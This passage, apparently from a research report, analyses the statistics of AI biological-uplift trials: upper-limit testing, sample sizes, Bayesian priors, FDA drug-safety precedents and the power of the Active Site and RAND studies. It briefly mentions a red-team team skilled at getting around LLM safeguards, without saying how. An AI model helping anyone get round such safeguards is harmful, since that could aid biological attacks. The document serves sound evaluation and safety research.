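Vaccaro and colleagues give TOST as their example of an equivalence test, but a safety decision needs only one half of it. A system that makes people much worse at building a weapon is not a danger, yet it would fail the test against the lower bound. The one-sided version, called *non-inferiority testing* in medicine, tests only the hypothesis that uplift is at least the threshold. Researchers reject that hypothesis if

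ln(U) + 1.645 × SE < ln(threshold)

or, equivalently, if the one-sided 95% upper limit for U is below the threshold. The limit is 3.13 in Study A and 1.49 in Study B.

*Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) proposes running an ordinary significance test first and an equivalence test only if the first finds nothing. For a safety study, it is better to run both every time, since a real uplift can still be too small to matter. The 90% interval gives both answers at once. With a threshold of U = 2:

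| 90% interval for U | Is there uplift? | Is it below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 to 1.49 | Not shown | Yes |
| 1.1 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.46 to 3.13 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1.3 to 4.0 | Yes | Not shown |
| 2.3 to 6.0 | Yes | No |

People most often misread the third row, in which the study has settled nothing.

Researchers have to fix the threshold beforehand, as Lakens (2017) recommends in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists. Otherwise, a developer that had seen Study A's results could say its threshold had always been 3.2. The claim that U is below 3.2 would still be statistically sound, but nobody would have shown that a U of 3.2 is tolerable. Publishing the upper limit itself guards against this, because readers can compare it with their own thresholds.

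### The burden of proof

The null hypothesis in an ordinary test is that the system gives no uplift. In the upper-limit test it is that uplift is at least the threshold, so anyone who wants to call the system safe has to supply evidence that uplift is lower. The table shows how this changes the value of a small study, using the 6.6% base rate, a threshold of U = 2 and a one-sided alpha of 0.05.

| People per arm | True U = 2: "no significant uplift" | True U = 2: passes the upper-limit test | True U = 1: passes the upper-limit test |
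|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 61% | 5% | 30% |
| 200 | 28% | 5% | 58% |
| 400 | 7% | 5% | 83% |
| 640 | 1% | 5% | 95% |

If a non-significant result is enough for release, a developer with a dangerous system can raise the system's chance of release from 1% to 61% by recruiting 76 people per arm instead of 640. Under the upper-limit rule, a smaller study does not improve a dangerous system's chance of release, and it makes a harmless system harder to clear. A developer that believes its system is harmless therefore has a reason to pay for a large trial.

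Noncompliance can still help a dangerous system pass, because it shrinks the measured U. If the true U is 2 and 10% of each arm does not comply, the system will pass about 21% of the time instead of 5% with 640 people per arm. With 2,000 per arm, it will pass about 43% of the time, because the larger study measures the wrong value more precisely. A claim of safety therefore needs evidence that the study could have detected uplift, as well as a low upper limit on U.

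### Sample sizes for ruling out an effect

The number of people per arm needed to rule out a given uplift is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] ÷ [ln(threshold U) − ln(true U)]²

As before, p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the control and AI arms. The first square brackets hold the variance that one person in each arm contributes to ln(U). The second hold the distance between the threshold and the truth, so the team has to guess the true uplift. For a system that gives none, a threshold of U = 5, a one-sided alpha of 0.05 and 95% power, the calculation runs:

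1. p₁ = p₂ = 0.066, so each arm contributes 0.934 ÷ 0.066 = 14.15, or 28.30 together
2. squared distance: (ln 5 − ln 1)² = 1.609² = 2.590
3. squared sum of the z-values: (1.645 + 1.645)² = 10.82
4. n = 10.82 × 28.30 ÷ 2.590, or about 118 people per arm

| Threshold to rule out | True U = 1 | True U = 1.2 | True U = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 5 | 118 | 137 | 160 |
| U = 3 | 254 | 332 | 447 |
| U = 2 | 640 | 1,070 | 2,040 |
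| U = 1.5 | 1,860 | 5,600 | 54,500 |

A system with a little uplift is much harder to clear than one with none. If a team assumes that U is 1 and recruits 640 people per arm, but the true U is 1.4, it has only a 58% chance of ruling out a doubling. The study could therefore be inconclusive even though the system is below the threshold, which is a drawback of putting the burden of proof on the developer.

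Ruling out U = 5 takes 118 people per arm, whereas *detecting* U = 5 with the same error rates takes 44. Much of the gap arises because a system that gives a fivefold uplift produces many successes from which to estimate the ratio, while a harmless one leaves only about eight in each arm. The approximation is also rough with so few successes. Adding up the probabilities of every pair of success counts that would rule out U = 5 gives a power of about 91%, so a team that wants a true 95% would need to recruit somewhat more people.

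An uplift threshold takes fewer participants to rule out if it is set in percentage points rather than as a ratio. At a 6.6% base rate, a doubling is a rise of 6.6 percentage points. Showing that the rise is smaller than that takes about 306 people per arm, compared with about 640 to show that the ratio is below two. With a ratio, the team also has to estimate the control rate precisely, because a control rate that is low by chance makes the same AI result look like a larger uplift.

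### When nobody succeeds

On a very hard task, nobody in the AI arm may succeed. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is then the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no successes among n people, is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

This approximation is the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 76 people, it gives the 3.9% upper limit mentioned earlier. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. With ten people, the rule gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% limit of about 4.6/n.

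Drug-safety researchers use the rule to plan studies. A team studying the painkiller methoxyflurane calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* explains that the team expected about 16 patients to develop liver problems even without the drug, so it added a comparison group. Uplift researchers face the same limitation. At a 6.6% base rate, an arm of 76 people would have no successes in fewer than 1% of studies, so the rule is useful mainly for tasks that novices almost never complete.

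On those tasks, the control arm may have no successes either, which leaves U undefined. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists reporting only the absolute difference as one remedy. The rule of three then gives a simple bound, because the rise in the success rate cannot exceed the success rate with AI. If none of 300 AI users succeed, the upper bound on the rise is one percentage point, whatever the controls did. 45 AI users without a success are enough to rule out a rise of 6.7 points, the limit from the central estimates in the earlier risk model.

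That bound applies to people like the participants, working under the same conditions. An upper limit of 3.9% is less reassuring for a product with many users, because it allows for up to 3,900 successes if 100,000 similar people tried. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for the event.

### The probability that uplift exceeds the threshold

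A confidence limit does not give the probability that the system is dangerous, which is what a decision-maker usually wants. A Bayesian analysis does, but it has to start from a *prior*, a judgment made before the study. With two competing hypotheses, the calculation is

odds after the study = odds before the study × Bayes factor

where the *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that U is 2 and a 70% chance that it is 1. Study A's data are 0.72 times as likely if U is 2 as if U is 1, so the chance of danger falls only from 30% to 23%. A developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards at any probability above 9%, so Study A would not change its decision. Study B has a Bayes factor of about 0.0012 and lowers the chance of danger to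 0.05%.

A fuller analysis allows every value of U and calculates the *posterior probability* that U exceeds the threshold. The next table uses three bell-shaped or flat priors for ln(U):

| Prior | Chance that U > 2 before the study | After Study A | After Study B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (95% sure that U is between 0.5 and 2) | 2.5% | 1.7% | below 0.01% |
| Flat (no value of ln(U) favoured) | not defined | 19% | below 0.01% |
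| Worried (95% sure that U is between 1 and 4) | 50% | 32% | about 0.01% |

The developer's choice of prior hardly affects the probability that U is 2 or more after Study B, but after Study A that probability ranges from 1.7% to 32%, depending mostly on the prior. With the flat prior, it equals the P value for the hypothesis that U is 2 or more (0.19 in Study A), so the Bayesian and ordinary analyses agree.

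A developer can exploit the dependence on the prior. Under a rule that allows release when the probability of danger is below 5%, the sceptical prior would permit release with no study at all, because it already puts the probability below that threshold. A Bayesian safety claim is therefore convincing only if it also holds under a prior that gives danger a higher but still reasonable probability. Someone other than the developer should choose that prior.

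### Limits on heart risk for diabetes drugs

Drug regulators have used upper limits as safety requirements for years. In 2007, for example, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted an advisory committee, and most members considered an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 on the relative risk reasonable, according to an FDA background document (2018).

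The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set out two limits for the risk ratio of events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Before approval, a company should show that the upper end of the ratio's two-sided 95% interval was below 1.8. After approval, it would generally have to run a further trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3, unless it had already shown this. Because the interval was two-sided, each limit amounted to a one-sided test at 0.025, stricter than the 0.05 used above.

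The FDA warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper limit below 1.8, because such a drug probably did raise the risk. In an uplift study with a threshold of 2, an interval from 1.3 to 1.8 would likewise suggest some uplift, even though the whole interval is below the threshold.

The FDA's limits greatly increased the amount of evidence collected on these drugs. In slides on the guidance, the SAS Institute, a statistical software company, calculates that ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8 takes 122 events and ruling out 1.3 takes 611. These figures match 90% power for a drug with no effect on risk. Three programmes that the FDA reviewed around the time of the guidance had recorded 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. Later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. If a drug has no effect on risk and the trial arms are equal in size, 18 events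 would typically give an upper confidence limit of about 2.5, and 1,222 events would give about 1.1.

By 2018, eight drugs had completed trials under the guidance. None raised the overall risk of the main events, and some lowered it. But the trials raised other concerns, including more hospital admissions for heart failure with one drug and more amputations with another. An upper limit on the risk of one outcome doesn't rule out a different harm. Similarly, a study that puts a low upper limit on uplift in cell culture doesn't show how much AI helps someone planning a cyberattack.

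The FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance and replaced its risk limits with minimum amounts of exposure to the drug. It recommends that companies collect at least 4,000 patient-years of data in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking the drug for a year and 500 for two years, and that they include set numbers of older patients and of patients with kidney or heart disease. The FDA's announcement (2020) confirmed that the agency would no longer require every company to rule out a specific degree of risk. The FDA's guidance page still labelled the document a draft in May 2026.

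This history supports setting strict limits at the start, when nobody knows whether a class of products is dangerous, and loosening them after a run of reassuring trials. It also suggests that if a strict limit is too expensive to meet before release, an AI developer could meet a looser one before offering a system through a monitored interface and the strict one before publishing the weights.

### The limit on heart-rhythm effects

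A second precedent concerns the QT interval, the time on a heart trace from the start of the heart's electrical activation to its recovery. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes. The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) contains rules that regulators and companies agreed on through the ICH, an international body that aligns drug requirements.

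A study counts as negative if the one-sided 95% upper limit on the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. This gives reasonable assurance that the true average is no more than about 5 milliseconds, a level at which drugs do not appear to cause the dangerous rhythm. A positive study leads to closer heart monitoring in later trials but does not block the drug.

Two further requirements guard against false reassurance from a poorly run study. Researchers give one group a *positive control*, a treatment known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study cannot detect that effect, finding no effect from the new drug means little. They also test the new drug at doses well above normal where that is safe.

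Uplift studies could use both a positive control and the equivalent of a high dose. For the positive control, a third group of participants could work with a human tutor whose help is known to raise success by about the threshold amount. If the tutored participants did no better than the control group, a null result for the AI system would not count as evidence against uplift of that size. The equivalent of a high dose would be to give trained users plenty of time with a system that has no safeguards.

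The FDA's revised question-and-answer document, *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), keeps the 10-millisecond limit. Companies can omit the positive control if they have tested the drug at a high enough multiple, commonly twice, of the highest exposure expected in patients. In some cases, they can also omit it if laboratory and animal evidence shows low risk. Without such evidence or a positive control, an upper limit below 10 milliseconds supports only the weaker conclusion that the true effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds. A weak uplift study could likewise support a weaker claim, such as "U is below 5" when the threshold is 2.

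### Where the comparison with AI fails

The diabetes trials counted the harm directly. The QT limit is based on experience with drugs that did and did not disturb the heart's rhythm, though the FDA still calls the QT interval an imperfect biomarker. Uplift researchers have only proxy tasks, and they have no record of AI-assisted attacks to calibrate those tasks against.

Regulators also set these limits on average effects, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that misuse risk depends on the worst case, a determined person who gets the most out of the system. Unlike patients, who do not search for the most harmful dose, attackers will look for the prompts and tools that help them most. Suppose AI raises the success rate of one user in twenty from 6.6% to 80% and does nothing for the rest. The average U is then about 1.6, and a large enough study would show that the system falls below a threshold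 of 2.

A drug keeps the same molecule through years of trials and use, but users can give an AI system new tools and more computing time, or retrain it on specialist data. Later AI systems are also usually more capable than the ones they replace. A series of reassuring studies is therefore weaker grounds for relaxing the limits than it was for diabetes drugs.

The people at risk also differ. A diabetic patient who accepts a small added risk to the heart benefits from lower blood sugar, and doctors can monitor the patient for problems. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the system, and one attack could harm thousands of them. A ratio of 1.3 or 1.8 that is tolerable for a drug is therefore not necessarily tolerable for AI.

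## How much power the published studies had

A null result is more reassuring the more likely the study was to detect a real effect. To work out that likelihood, readers need to know the size of each arm, how well the control arm did and how much individual results varied. The 2025 laboratory trial and RAND's smaller study of attack planning both reported these details.

### The Active Site trial

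Active Site, a research group, ran the laboratory trial of 153 novices. One of the people behind the trial explains the motive in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work. The trial's LLMs ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

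Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power at a one-sided alpha of 0.05. They used pilot simulations to set an assumed success rate for each of the three core tasks, and allowed for some correlation between two of them. This gave expected success rates for the whole sequence of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. Detecting that difference takes about 75 people per arm, and they aimed to enrol 160 in total to cover dropouts.

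| Task | Assumed, internet → LLM | Observed, internet → LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 55.3% → 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18.4% → 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 11.8% → 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 5.2% |

(The observed rates for cloning and virus production follow from the published differences and ratios.)

The assumptions were nearly right for the control arm in cell culture but far too optimistic for the other two tasks. Multiplying the three observed control rates gives a success rate of about 1% for the whole sequence. The actual rate was 6.6% because the same people tended to succeed at all three tasks, and because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success on each task had been independent, the control arm would probably have had one success instead of five.

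The planned U of 2.1 was the effect the researchers expected. They stated no safety threshold, and they point out that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. The forecasters' median prediction, a U of 2.25, was also an estimate of the likely effect.

Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered because so few people in either arm succeeded. They are right if the effect is measured as a ratio, but not if it is measured as a rise in percentage points. The table gives the power of a trial with 76 people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, calculated with the normal approximation.

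| True rates, internet → LLM | U | Rise (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% → 40.4% (the plan) | 2.1 | 21.6 | 91% |
| 12% → 27% (the median forecast) | 2.25 | 15 | 77% |
| 6.6% → 14.2% (planned ratio, observed base rate) | 2.1 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 6.6% → 28.2% (planned rise, observed base rate) | 4.3 | 21.6 | 98% |

If LLMs had raised success by the planned 21.6 points, the trial would almost certainly have detected it, because results vary less when success is rare. However, the low base rate left the trial without enough power to detect a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues' own power calculation also concerns ratios.

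### Reading the result against a threshold

The observed U was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The next table compares that interval with several possible thresholds.

| Smallest uplift that matters | Power at the observed base rate | Does the 95% interval exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| U = 1.5 | 18% | No |
| U = 2 | 39% | No |
| U = 2.8 | 73% | Yes |
| U = 5 | about 99% | Yes |

A developer worried only about a fivefold uplift therefore got a clear answer from this "underpowered" trial, while a developer worried about a doubling did not. (The 2.8 is Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk in its Claude Opus 4 trial, which involved writing plans, so it may not suit laboratory work.)

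The trial came close to ruling out a doubling of the success rate. With the type of interval that Hong and colleagues used, the one-sided 95% upper limit for U is about 2.2. The matching limit on the rise in success is about 5.4 percentage points, which is below the 6.6 points that a doubling from 6.6% would add. The two limits lead to different conclusions because the control rate is uncertain. If the true control rate were 3%, for example, a doubling would add only 3 points, which is within the 5.4-point limit.

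With a threshold in percentage points, the trial can therefore support a claim of safety that it cannot support with a ratio. In the invented risk model used earlier to set a threshold, the central estimates allowed a rise of 6.7 points, so the trial would support a claim that mid-2025 LLMs are safe for novices like these to use. At the dangerous end of that model's range, the limit was one point, and the trial would not support that claim. Researchers who choose between the two kinds of threshold after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the conclusion they want.

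The individual tasks add more information. Hong and colleagues also preregistered a milestone for each task.

| Task | U for full success (95% interval) | U for the milestone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.46) |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06) |
| Virus production | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.99 (0.44 to 2.19) |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55) |

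The cell culture result excludes a doubling, but the control success rate was already too high for one to be possible. The cloning result is more informative because only 18% of controls succeeded, so a doubling of full success was possible, and the interval excludes it. For virus production and RNA quantification, the data are consistent with a U of 3 or more.

Milestones did not make the comparison much more precise, because Hong and colleagues placed them late in each task and few people reached them. The virus production milestone was also not a true halfway point, because it measured something different from the final criterion. Among LLM users, 18% met the final criterion but only 13% met the milestone.

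Hong and colleagues' pooled model gave a U of 1.42 for a typical task. From this model, they estimated an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all on such a task, and a 77.8% probability for the core sequence. If the uncertainty in ln(U) follows a bell curve, the model's credible intervals imply a probability of about 13% that U exceeds 2 on a typical task, and about 7% for the core sequence. A developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would use the 9% cut-off, which falls between these two figures, so its decision would depend on which figure it used.

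### RAND's study of attack planning

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested two LLMs from the summer of 2023, labeled A and B, which developers replaced long ago. Teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four scenarios and wrote a plan. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams had the internet plus an LLM, so four teams worked without an LLM and eight worked with one.

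Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues measured viability as the geometric mean of the two scores, so that a plan could not score well on one strength alone. Teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (P = 0.64).

The report gives no confidence interval, but it lists every team's score, so readers can calculate one. A standard t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a 95% interval from −1.25 to +0.80 points. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs making plans noticeably worse or somewhat better. For LLM A alone, the interval is about −1.8 to +2.0.

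With so few teams, the study had 95% power only for a difference of about 2.2 standard deviations, or two points on the nine-point scale. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with LLM access. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. That score may be too high, because only four experts assessed the plan and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, a four-point gap among teams with the same kind of access makes an average effect of half a point very hard to detect. If teams vary as much as the original twelve did, detecting an average difference of one point with 95% power would take 21 teams per arm, or 126 people in total.

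How informative the study is again depends on the threshold. RAND's scale counts a plan as "satisfactory" from 7 upwards. If an LLM typically raised plans from 3.5 to 7, the difference would have been far outside the interval, so the study rules out an effect that large. But an attacker needs only one good plan. None of the 11 teams with an LLM reached 7, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 24% for such teams.

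The combined score may also have hidden some help from LLM A. Teams with LLM A scored higher than the internet-only team on operational feasibility in three scenarios and equalled it in the fourth, but they scored lower on biology in three scenarios. Chat logs show that LLM A refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to the internet. The null result therefore applies to a system with its safeguards on, used by people who mostly could not get around them, and is weak evidence about the same system without safeguards.

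### How the trials compare

The next table gives the smallest effect that each trial could detect with 95% power at a two-sided alpha of 0.05, without correction for small samples or multiple tests. Developers have since released successors to every model in the table.

| Trial | Models | Size | Result | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 76 and 77 people | U = 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | U of about 4.2 |
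| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 57 people, many tasks each | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Odds ratio of about 2.4 |
| Los Alamos pilot | ChatGPT o1 | 5 and 5 people | First-attempt success: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without | None |
| OpenAI's 2024 trial | GPT-4 | 25 and 25 experts, 25 and 25 students | Experts' accuracy +0.88 out of 10, not significant after correction | 1.0 standard deviation |
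| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | 8 teams with an LLM, 4 without | −0.22 out of 9 (−1.25 to 0.80) | 2.2 standard deviations |

The figure for Zhang and colleagues comes from the width of their interval. The Los Alamos pilot was too small to detect even the largest possible effect with 95% power. If the true success rate were 20% for controls and 100% for people with ChatGPT, a trial of that size would still miss the difference about a quarter of the time.

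An effect of one standard deviation is already large, since the average AI user then outscores 84% of the controls. With eight people per arm, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.8 standard deviations, so the average AI user would have to outscore 96% of the controls. The usual correction for small samples raises the smallest detectable effect to nearly 2 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues criticize the existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate samples, missing control conditions and methods too inconsistent to compare. Hands-on laboratory studies were even rarer before the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, Los Alamos and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and describe such studies as pilots with ten or fewer people, short exercises or both.

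Small samples matter most when a result lands near a threshold, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4 (2.53 against a limit of 2.8) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.97 against 2). Suppose, for illustration, that scores in the Opus 4 trial had a standard deviation of 20 points around the control average of 25. The 95% interval for U would then depend on the number of people as follows:

- with 8 per arm, about 1.4 to 4.6
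- with 25 per arm, about 1.8 to 3.6
- with 195 per arm, narrow enough for the one-sided upper limit to fall to 2.8

With the same assumed spread, a trial would need more than 5,000 people per arm to show that a model with a measured U of 1.97 was below 2. In both cases, the result of a rule that compared only the estimate with the threshold would have depended largely on luck. Under a rule based on the upper limit, either trial would have had to be far larger than any laboratory study so far to show that uplift was below the threshold.

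### What researchers disclose

Published trials are only part of the evidence. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial concerns. Seven of the studies aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, although Paskov and colleagues approached industry several times.

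Trials that find dangerous uplift are more likely to be withheld from publication for security reasons than trials that find none. The public record may therefore look more reassuring than the full record, and a reader who counts published null results will be misled. A commercial interest in good news would have the same effect.

Paskov and colleagues note that when researchers do publish, they often give only headline results and leave out details of the method for safety reasons. Those reasons apply to the tasks and the participants' answers, but rarely to the number of people in each arm, the control arm's result, the spread of scores, the planned threshold or the choice of test, none of which helps anyone build a weapon. Readers need only these details to work out what a study could have missed.

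The Active Site trial illustrates how much researchers can safely share. Hong and colleagues published their preregistration, statistical plan and analysis code, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security authorized publication. They also disclosed that one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the LLMs in the trial. Each of the two main funders had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

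A legal duty to test does not guarantee a study with enough power. Mouton and colleagues describe President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies with the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons. Companies had to report their findings to the federal government but not to the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a rule of this kind sets no minimum power and no threshold, a company can comply with a trial of ten people, and outsiders will not learn how small it was.

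Developers have voluntarily promised to track dangerous uplift, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that companies use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices. Two companies could therefore both report "no significant uplift" even if one had ruled out a doubling and the other could not have detected a fivefold increase.

### How people used the null results

RAND's summary of its study states that existing LLMs "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. This is accurate if "measurably" is taken literally, since the study could reliably measure only very large changes. The report goes further, concluding that planning such an attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier of LLMs". The low scores of all the plans support that conclusion better than the comparison between the arms does. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how far beyond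 the frontier such planning was, and say that future work should include more researchers and more LLMs to make the test more sensitive.

Active Site's own wording fits its data more closely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and adds that LLMs showed signs of modestly helping with individual tasks. The interval supports the conclusion about a large effect if "large" means a U above 2.6. Hong and colleagues warn separately that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because future users will be more practised and may combine LLMs with better tools.

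According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a U of 5. If the likelihood rose in a straight line from no change at U = 1 to double at U = 5, the trial's upper limit of 2.62 would correspond to an increase of about 40%. This estimate is crude because a world in which novices get a fivefold uplift would probably have more capable AI in other ways too, so the forecast does not isolate the effect of laboratory help.

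The forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. Because they saw both, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from respondents' wish not to stand out. The trial is also weak support for a consensus, because it is a single study and its results leave open both a harmful and a helpful effect.

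Some critics accepted the null result but argued that novices were the wrong people to test. They reasoned that experts know what to ask and can spot bad advice, so experts should benefit from a capable model long before novices do. By the time a trial detected uplift among novices, the danger from experts would already be well advanced. They added that past attackers were often trained, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology.

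The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a vast scale, the United States would have about 300 such people, but the expected number among 200,000 biology PhDs would be only 0.2. The Active Site trial cannot settle this argument because it included no experts, and a larger sample of novices would not help.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a disagreement over why LLMs made so little difference in the trial. Some people took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Both explanations predict a null result, but only the second implies that better models will soon change it.

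The trial offers some support for the first reading. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any LLM, perhaps because people learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it. Over the eight weeks, LLM users also lost confidence that the LLMs were helping, while controls became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them.

The pattern across tasks is evidence against tacit knowledge being the only barrier. LLM users had their clearest advantage in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique. They had no advantage in cloning, even though part of it, choosing the right DNA fragments, is purely computational. If tacit knowledge were the only barrier, LLMs should have helped more with choosing fragments than with cell culture.

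Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks to find out what went wrong. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 LLM users as having requested the correct cloning materials. Only 12 finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only a few of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 60 people requested any materials, 33 of them used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

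They also found that the LLMs often gave wrong advice, that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled poor prompts much worse. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan from the start, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 LLM users would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the controls, for a U of about 1.75. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 29 people who found the right approach were likely more capable than the rest.

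If success on the full sequence had risen in the same proportion, about eight LLM users would have completed it instead of four, giving a U of about 1.6. A repeat of the trial with 76 people per arm would have only about a 22% chance of detecting an uplift of that size. Detecting it with 95% power would require about 1,080 people per arm, at a one-sided alpha of 0.05.
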